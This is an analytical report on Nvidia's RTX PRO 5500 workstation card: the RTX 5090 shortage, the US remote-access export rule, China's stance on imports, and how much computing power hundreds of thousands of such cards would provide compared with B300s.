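Nvidia's explanation is a shortage of memory and other components, and there is good evidence that demand from AI data centers had made memory scarce. Nvidia reportedly had a refreshed RTX 50 Super series ready but held it back because 3GB memory chips cost too much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*.

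The RTX 5090 was also becoming scarce long before Nvidia listed the RTX PRO 5500. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia GPUs like RTX 5090 may become scarce* describes a German seller who was struggling to get cards in early 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* cites an industry forum post from about the same time, which claimed that Nvidia was concentrating on three gaming cards with less memory.

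But memory does not fully explain the shortage. The memory chips for an RTX 5090 cost only about $320 in the summer. Buyers were paying thousands of dollars above the official price, so Nvidia could have passed a much higher memory cost on to them. If the chips were unavailable at any price, other gaming cards with 2GB chips should have run short too.

There was also an early sign that GB202 itself was scarce. The cooling company Noctua wanted to make an RTX 5090 with Asus but could not get enough of the chips because of demand from AI and workstation buyers, according to Particle.news' *GB202 Shortage Stalls Noctua RTX 5090 Plans*. The article is an automated summary of an interview Noctua gave to another website, so it is not a strong source, though Noctua spoke on the record. It dates from April or earlier, when the professional card competing for these chips would have been mainly the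 RTX PRO 6000.

A memory shortage, like a chip shortage, might encourage Nvidia to favor professional cards. An RTX PRO 5500 uses 2.6 times as much memory as an RTX 5090, but at the Chinese price it sells for $136 per gigabyte, compared with $62 for an RTX 5090 at $1,999.

### AI buyers of gaming cards

AI companies may also have bought the RTX 5090s that Nvidia did ship. TweakTown reported in September that the cards were going into AI servers in bulk. Buying them made economic sense for a company serving many copies of a small model, because an RTX 5090 still cost much less per unit of bandwidth than a professional card.

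The direct evidence that server builders were buying the cards by the pallet is poor, and TechRadar warned that the photos behind the story may be AI-generated. If the story is broadly true, gamers could find the RTX 5090 out of stock even though Nvidia was shipping as many as before. The board partner's account suggests that the October shortage had another cause as well, because higher demand for finished cards would not by itself stop a partner from ordering parts.

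### How strong the case is

Nvidia has probably moved at least some GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 to professional cards. It had a strong financial reason to do so, a board partner could not order the parts, and Fisher did not deny it. The claim that Nvidia has ended RTX 5090 production is much weaker, because Fisher's direct denial outweighs an anonymous factory notice.

The RTX PRO 5500 is unlikely to have caused most of the shortage by October. Chinese buyers expected only about 60,000 cards by early March 2027, and a flagship gaming card sold worldwide probably needs more chips than that over the same months. The RTX PRO 6000 had been using GB202 chips since 2025, and strong demand had nearly doubled its price. The RTX PRO 5500 could matter much more in 2027, when Nvidia would need 700,000 chips to meet one Chinese buyer's projection.

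Three monthly figures would be largely enough to identify the main cause of the RTX 5090 shortage: how many good GB202 chips Nvidia receives, how many of them go into RTX 5090 kits, and how many RTX 5090s reach shops. The table shows what to expect of these figures if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause | Good GB202 chips | Share going to the RTX 5090 | RTX 5090s shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
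| Nvidia moved chips to professional cards | steady or rising | falls | fewer |
| TSMC made fewer GB202 chips | falling | about the same | fewer |
| Memory ran short | steady, with unused chips piling up | falls, but professional cards get no more chips | fewer |
| AI companies bought the gaming cards | steady | about the same | about the same |

Nvidia has the first two figures but has not published them. Its board partners know how many kits they receive, so monthly counts from several partners before and after October would be much better evidence than one partner's account.

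## Government policy and the dispute over sales to China

By early December 2026, the US government had not restricted sales of the RTX PRO 5500 to China, and China's government had signaled that it might let companies buy the card. A US rule that took effect on November 19 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent more powerful chips abroad. The rule almost certainly does not cover this card, but it probably makes the card more attractive.

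### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

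The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese, as under the earlier rules. Anyone who ships advanced chips to such a data center, knowing what it will do with them, needs a license, and BIS decides on each application case by case. The rule also has these provisions:

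- A data center that starts serving such companies after it receives the chips needs a license at that point.
- Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.
- Advanced chips need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

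"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS adds up the TPP of the chips in one data center, or in several that share work over a network. About 760 H200s or 200 B300s reach the threshold. Each B300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000.

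### Whether the rule covers the card

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in export classification 3A090, computers in 4A090, and related products. Classification 3A090 sets limits on TPP and performance density, but it exempts cards, such as workstation cards, that have a TPP below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed by their maker for data centers. A computer that contains only exempt cards is outside 4A090.

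If Nvidia can sell the RTX PRO 5500 in China without a license because of this exemption, the remote-access rule does not apply to the card either. A data center in Malaysia could then install thousands of them and rent them all to ByteDance. This conclusion is based on the definitions alone, and BIS does not seem to have ruled publicly on the card. It would probably change if BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for data centers, because the limit would then be a TPP of 2,400.

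Some buyers want the RTX PRO 5500 for data centers. Weimob, a Chinese company that provides software for online commerce and marketing, plans a cluster of about 5,000 cards and intends to lease spare capacity to other businesses, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). Each card has a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 4,800, so the cluster's combined TPP would be up to 24 million, twice the threshold for remote access. But the exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, not on how Weimob plans to use it.

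The rule could still increase demand for the card. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) notes that Chinese companies had been developing models on powerful Nvidia chips rented abroad. Those that lose this access will need other hardware, and the RTX PRO 5500 is one of the few Nvidia products they can buy without a license.

### The administration and Congress

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, but it disclosed in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the wording to mean that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", TechSpot reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused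 Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months.

This dispute matters for the RTX PRO 5500 because Commerce decides whether the workstation exemption continues. A stricter reading of the exemption seems more likely if Treasury and the National Security Council keep their influence over chip policy, though neither has publicly proposed one for this card.

Democrats in Congress opened several inquiries in November. On November 12 a group of senators urged Commerce to deal with remote access, smuggling and Chinese companies' US subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Senior House Democrats asked Commerce for records of its Megaspeed investigation by December 1. The top Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees also began investigating the administration's dealings with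 Nvidia after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

These inquiries mainly concern how restricted chips reached Chinese users and how officials dealt with Nvidia. They could affect the RTX PRO 5500 if Congress later examined what Nvidia may sell openly. In its public statement on the Megaspeed case, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes.

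### China's position on imports

In September 2026, about two weeks after Nvidia listed the card, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies how many they planned to buy. The ministry also signaled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had told such companies to stop buying the RTX PRO 6000D, which has almost the same hardware.

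The ministry does not seem to have announced a decision by early December. Tansun and Weimob made their plans public anyway, so they presumably did not expect the government to stop them. But the ministry now knows what the largest buyers want, and it could still limit their purchases or ask them to buy some Chinese chips in return.

On December 2, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would shift part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese chips. The companies may be responding to official pressure, or they may doubt that Nvidia will deliver.

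Beijing has criticized the US remote-access rule as "economic coercion", the Associated Press reported. It objects to losing access to American computing power even though it has tried to discourage imports itself. A government can want its companies to rely less on American chips and still object when the US decides how quickly they must do so.

### The supply of Chinese chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot meet demand at home. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that the company was limiting foreign sales for this reason. 정 attributes the shortage to a lack of factories and equipment. China can design powerful AI chips but has trouble making them in large numbers.

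John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described the same bottleneck in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He argued that export controls had kept the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT from producing key components at scale. He also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity and giving Huawei priority. Moolenaar wanted to keep the controls, so he had a reason to stress their success, but Xu's statement nine months later is consistent with his account.

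There is less evidence about Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, and neither company's output for 2026 seems to be public. Alibaba's large order for Nvidia cards suggests that T-Head cannot yet supply everything its parent needs. It could also mean that some of Alibaba's software runs better on Nvidia hardware.

The November rule may make the shortage worse. It gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have their chips made at TSMC in Taiwan, which would leave more of them competing for SMIC's limited capacity.

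### The arguments for and against sales

Few people in this dispute have discussed the RTX PRO 5500 itself. Most of the American arguments date from 2025 and concern the H20 or H200, which have NVLink and much faster memory.

| Who | Position | What they were discussing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, October 2026 | US curbs are "outdated" | this card |
| China's industry ministry, September 2026 | may allow purchases | this card |
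| Jensen Huang, before he resigned | selling abroad helps US companies compete with Chinese ones | chip exports in general |
| Howard Lutnick, July 2025 | China gets only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip | H20 |
| John Moolenaar, July 2025 | fast memory makes the chip too useful for inference | H20 |
| John Moolenaar, December 2025 | total computing power matters | H200 |
| Chinese government, November 2026 | US controls are "economic coercion" | remote-access rule |

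Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs when the Chinese orders became public in October, Stan reported. Huang had earlier lobbied President Trump to allow some direct sales to China and keep export controls loose. He argued that American companies would help hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. By this reasoning, each order Nvidia wins would deny Huawei money for its next chip, and Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware.

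The first part of this argument is weak while Chinese chips are scarce. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an order for RTX PRO 5500s takes few sales from it. The second part is stronger. A developer who has spent years with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would have to adapt and retest a lot of software to switch. Chinese chipmakers may also find it harder to raise money for new factories if investors expect plenty of Nvidia cards.

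Critics worry more about what Chinese companies would do with the chips. In July 2025, a letter to the Commerce Department called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and warned that sales would help modernize the Chinese military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that Moolenaar objected in particular to the H20's high-bandwidth memory, which he called critical for inference.

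That objection applies much less to a single RTX PRO 5500, which has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. The card might even pass a test Moolenaar proposed in 2025. He wanted Commerce to allow chips that were only a "slight technical improvement" on China's own, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. Published estimates give Huawei's 910C about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3,200 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than twice what the RTX PRO 5500 offers on either measure. (Moolenaar does not regard the 910C as a fair standard, because he says Huawei got its parts illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers.)

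The argument in his December 2025 letter about the H200 applies better to this card. He wrote that aggregate computing power was what mattered as AI evolved, Nellis reported for Reuters. By that standard, millions of modest cards could be a bigger concern than a few thousand powerful ones.

Chinese officials who favor domestic chips have mostly shown it through their decisions, and none seems to have argued publicly against the RTX PRO 5500. They probably favor domestic chips because the US could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, and because Chinese chipmakers need large customers to improve their products. Neither reason justifies refusing every Nvidia card while domestic chips are sold out, which may be why the ministry was more open to imports in 2026.

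### How much computing power 700,000 cards provide

One large buyer's internal projection put deliveries to China at 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. At 1,398 gigabytes a second each, their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 122,000 B300s, which have 8,000 gigabytes a second each:

700,000 × 1,398 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 122,000

The result depends heavily on which property one compares. The speeds below assume that each card runs right at the export limit.

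| Property | One RTX PRO 5500 | One B300 | B300s equal to 700,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84GB | 288GB | 204,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 122,000 |
| 8-bit speed, trillions of operations/s | at most 600 | about 4,500 | at most 93,000 |
| 4-bit speed, trillions of operations/s | at most 1,200 | about 15,000 | at most 56,000 |

The 122,000 figure is too high for training. Training depends more on computing speed, so even the 8-bit comparison lowers the figure to 93,000. The links between chips lower it further, since a B300's NVLink is about 14 times as fast as the RTX PRO 5500's PCI Express connection. The disadvantage is greater for large models because they spread over more machines. Matching the 2,304GB of memory in one server with eight B300s takes 28 RTX PRO 5500s in at least four eight-card servers, so much of the data has to cross a network between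 machines.

ByteDance and other Chinese companies found in early tests that they could link many RTX PRO 5500s to pretrain small models, according to 정, who cites The Information. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) A rough calculation supports this. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. If 10,000 cards each averaged 35% of 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, they would finish in about 20 days. If slow links cut the average to 20%, they would need about 35 days.

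A training run 100 times as large would take those 10,000 cards more than five years. With 100,000 cards it would take about 200 days in theory, but a group that size would probably lose much more time to communication and broken hardware.

For inference, 122,000 can be about right when each card serves one user at a time, because memory bandwidth then sets the speed. With many users, the memory left for their conversations matters too. This table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 70B, with 4,000 tokens per user and as many users as fit. The speeds are theoretical maximums.

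| Model and use | RTX PRO 5500, tokens/s | B300, tokens/s | B300s equal to 700,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits, one user | 20 | 114 | 122,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 8 bits, many users | 2,410 | 14,830 | 114,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits, many users | 620 | 5,360 | 81,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits, many users | 168 | 4,620 | 25,000 |

In the last row, the RTX PRO 5500 has only 14GB left for conversations after loading the model, while the B300 has 218GB. The B300 can therefore serve 166 users at once and the RTX PRO 5500 only 10. A company with 700,000 cards would do much better running small models, or large ones at 4 bits.

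Supporters of allowing sales are right that the card is a poor substitute for a B300 in training the largest models. Opponents also have a point, because 700,000 of the cards would add a lot of inference capacity, which is what the buyers mainly want.

The totals could be much larger. According to 정, The Information reported in early December that Chinese orders had passed 10 million and that Nvidia planned to make six million cards over the next one to two years. Six million over two years would match the limit of three million a year that one of Reuters' sources gave. The plan is harder to reconcile with only 700,000 cards for China by the end of 2027, unless production grows late or Nvidia sells most of the cards elsewhere. If all six million went to China, their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of about 1.05 million B300s.

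### Whether a limit on each chip can work

A limit on each chip's performance makes computing power more expensive but doesn't cap the total. To match one B300's memory bandwidth, a Chinese buyer needs 5.7 RTX PRO 5500s, which cost about $65,000 and can draw 3,400 watts, compared with up to about 1,400 watts for the B300. Matching its 4-bit speed takes at least 12.5 cards, which cost $142,500 and can draw 7,500 watts. The buyer also needs more servers, more space and more staff to replace broken parts.

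These costs may keep a company from competing with the best American developers on work that needs fast links between chips, but if the work can easily be split among separate cards, a buyer with enough money and electricity can order more of them.

BIS introduced its 2023 density limit to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in the National Law Review, but it exempted workstation cards. Nvidia's workstation cards had at most 48GB of memory then, and BIS had little reason to expect orders for millions of them.

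BIS has since limited quantity too. It caps H200 exports to China at half of US shipments, measured by total TPP, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The remote-access limit is also based on total TPP. Neither limit applies to a card that needs no license, even though 700,000 RTX PRO 5500s could have a combined TPP of 3.36 billion, 280 times the remote-access threshold.

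For now, the effective cap is how many cards Nvidia can make and chooses to send to China.

The US could lower the limit for each workstation card, but this would also restrict gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 D V2, and buyers could again respond by ordering more. A license requirement for large orders would be more precise. If it applied to orders above 2,500 cards, which together have a TPP of 12 million, it would cover both Tansun's and Weimob's purchases. But buyers could split their orders among subsidiaries and resellers, so BIS would have to identify the actual buyer in each case.

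A national quota would be harder to avoid, since Nvidia is the only source of the chip and knows how many it makes. Nvidia would still have to track cards that partners such as PNY sell through distributors in other countries. BIS would also have to choose what to count, such as TPP or memory bandwidth. A quota based on TPP would treat 700,000 cards as equal to at most 56,000 B300s, less than half the number under a quota based on memory bandwidth.
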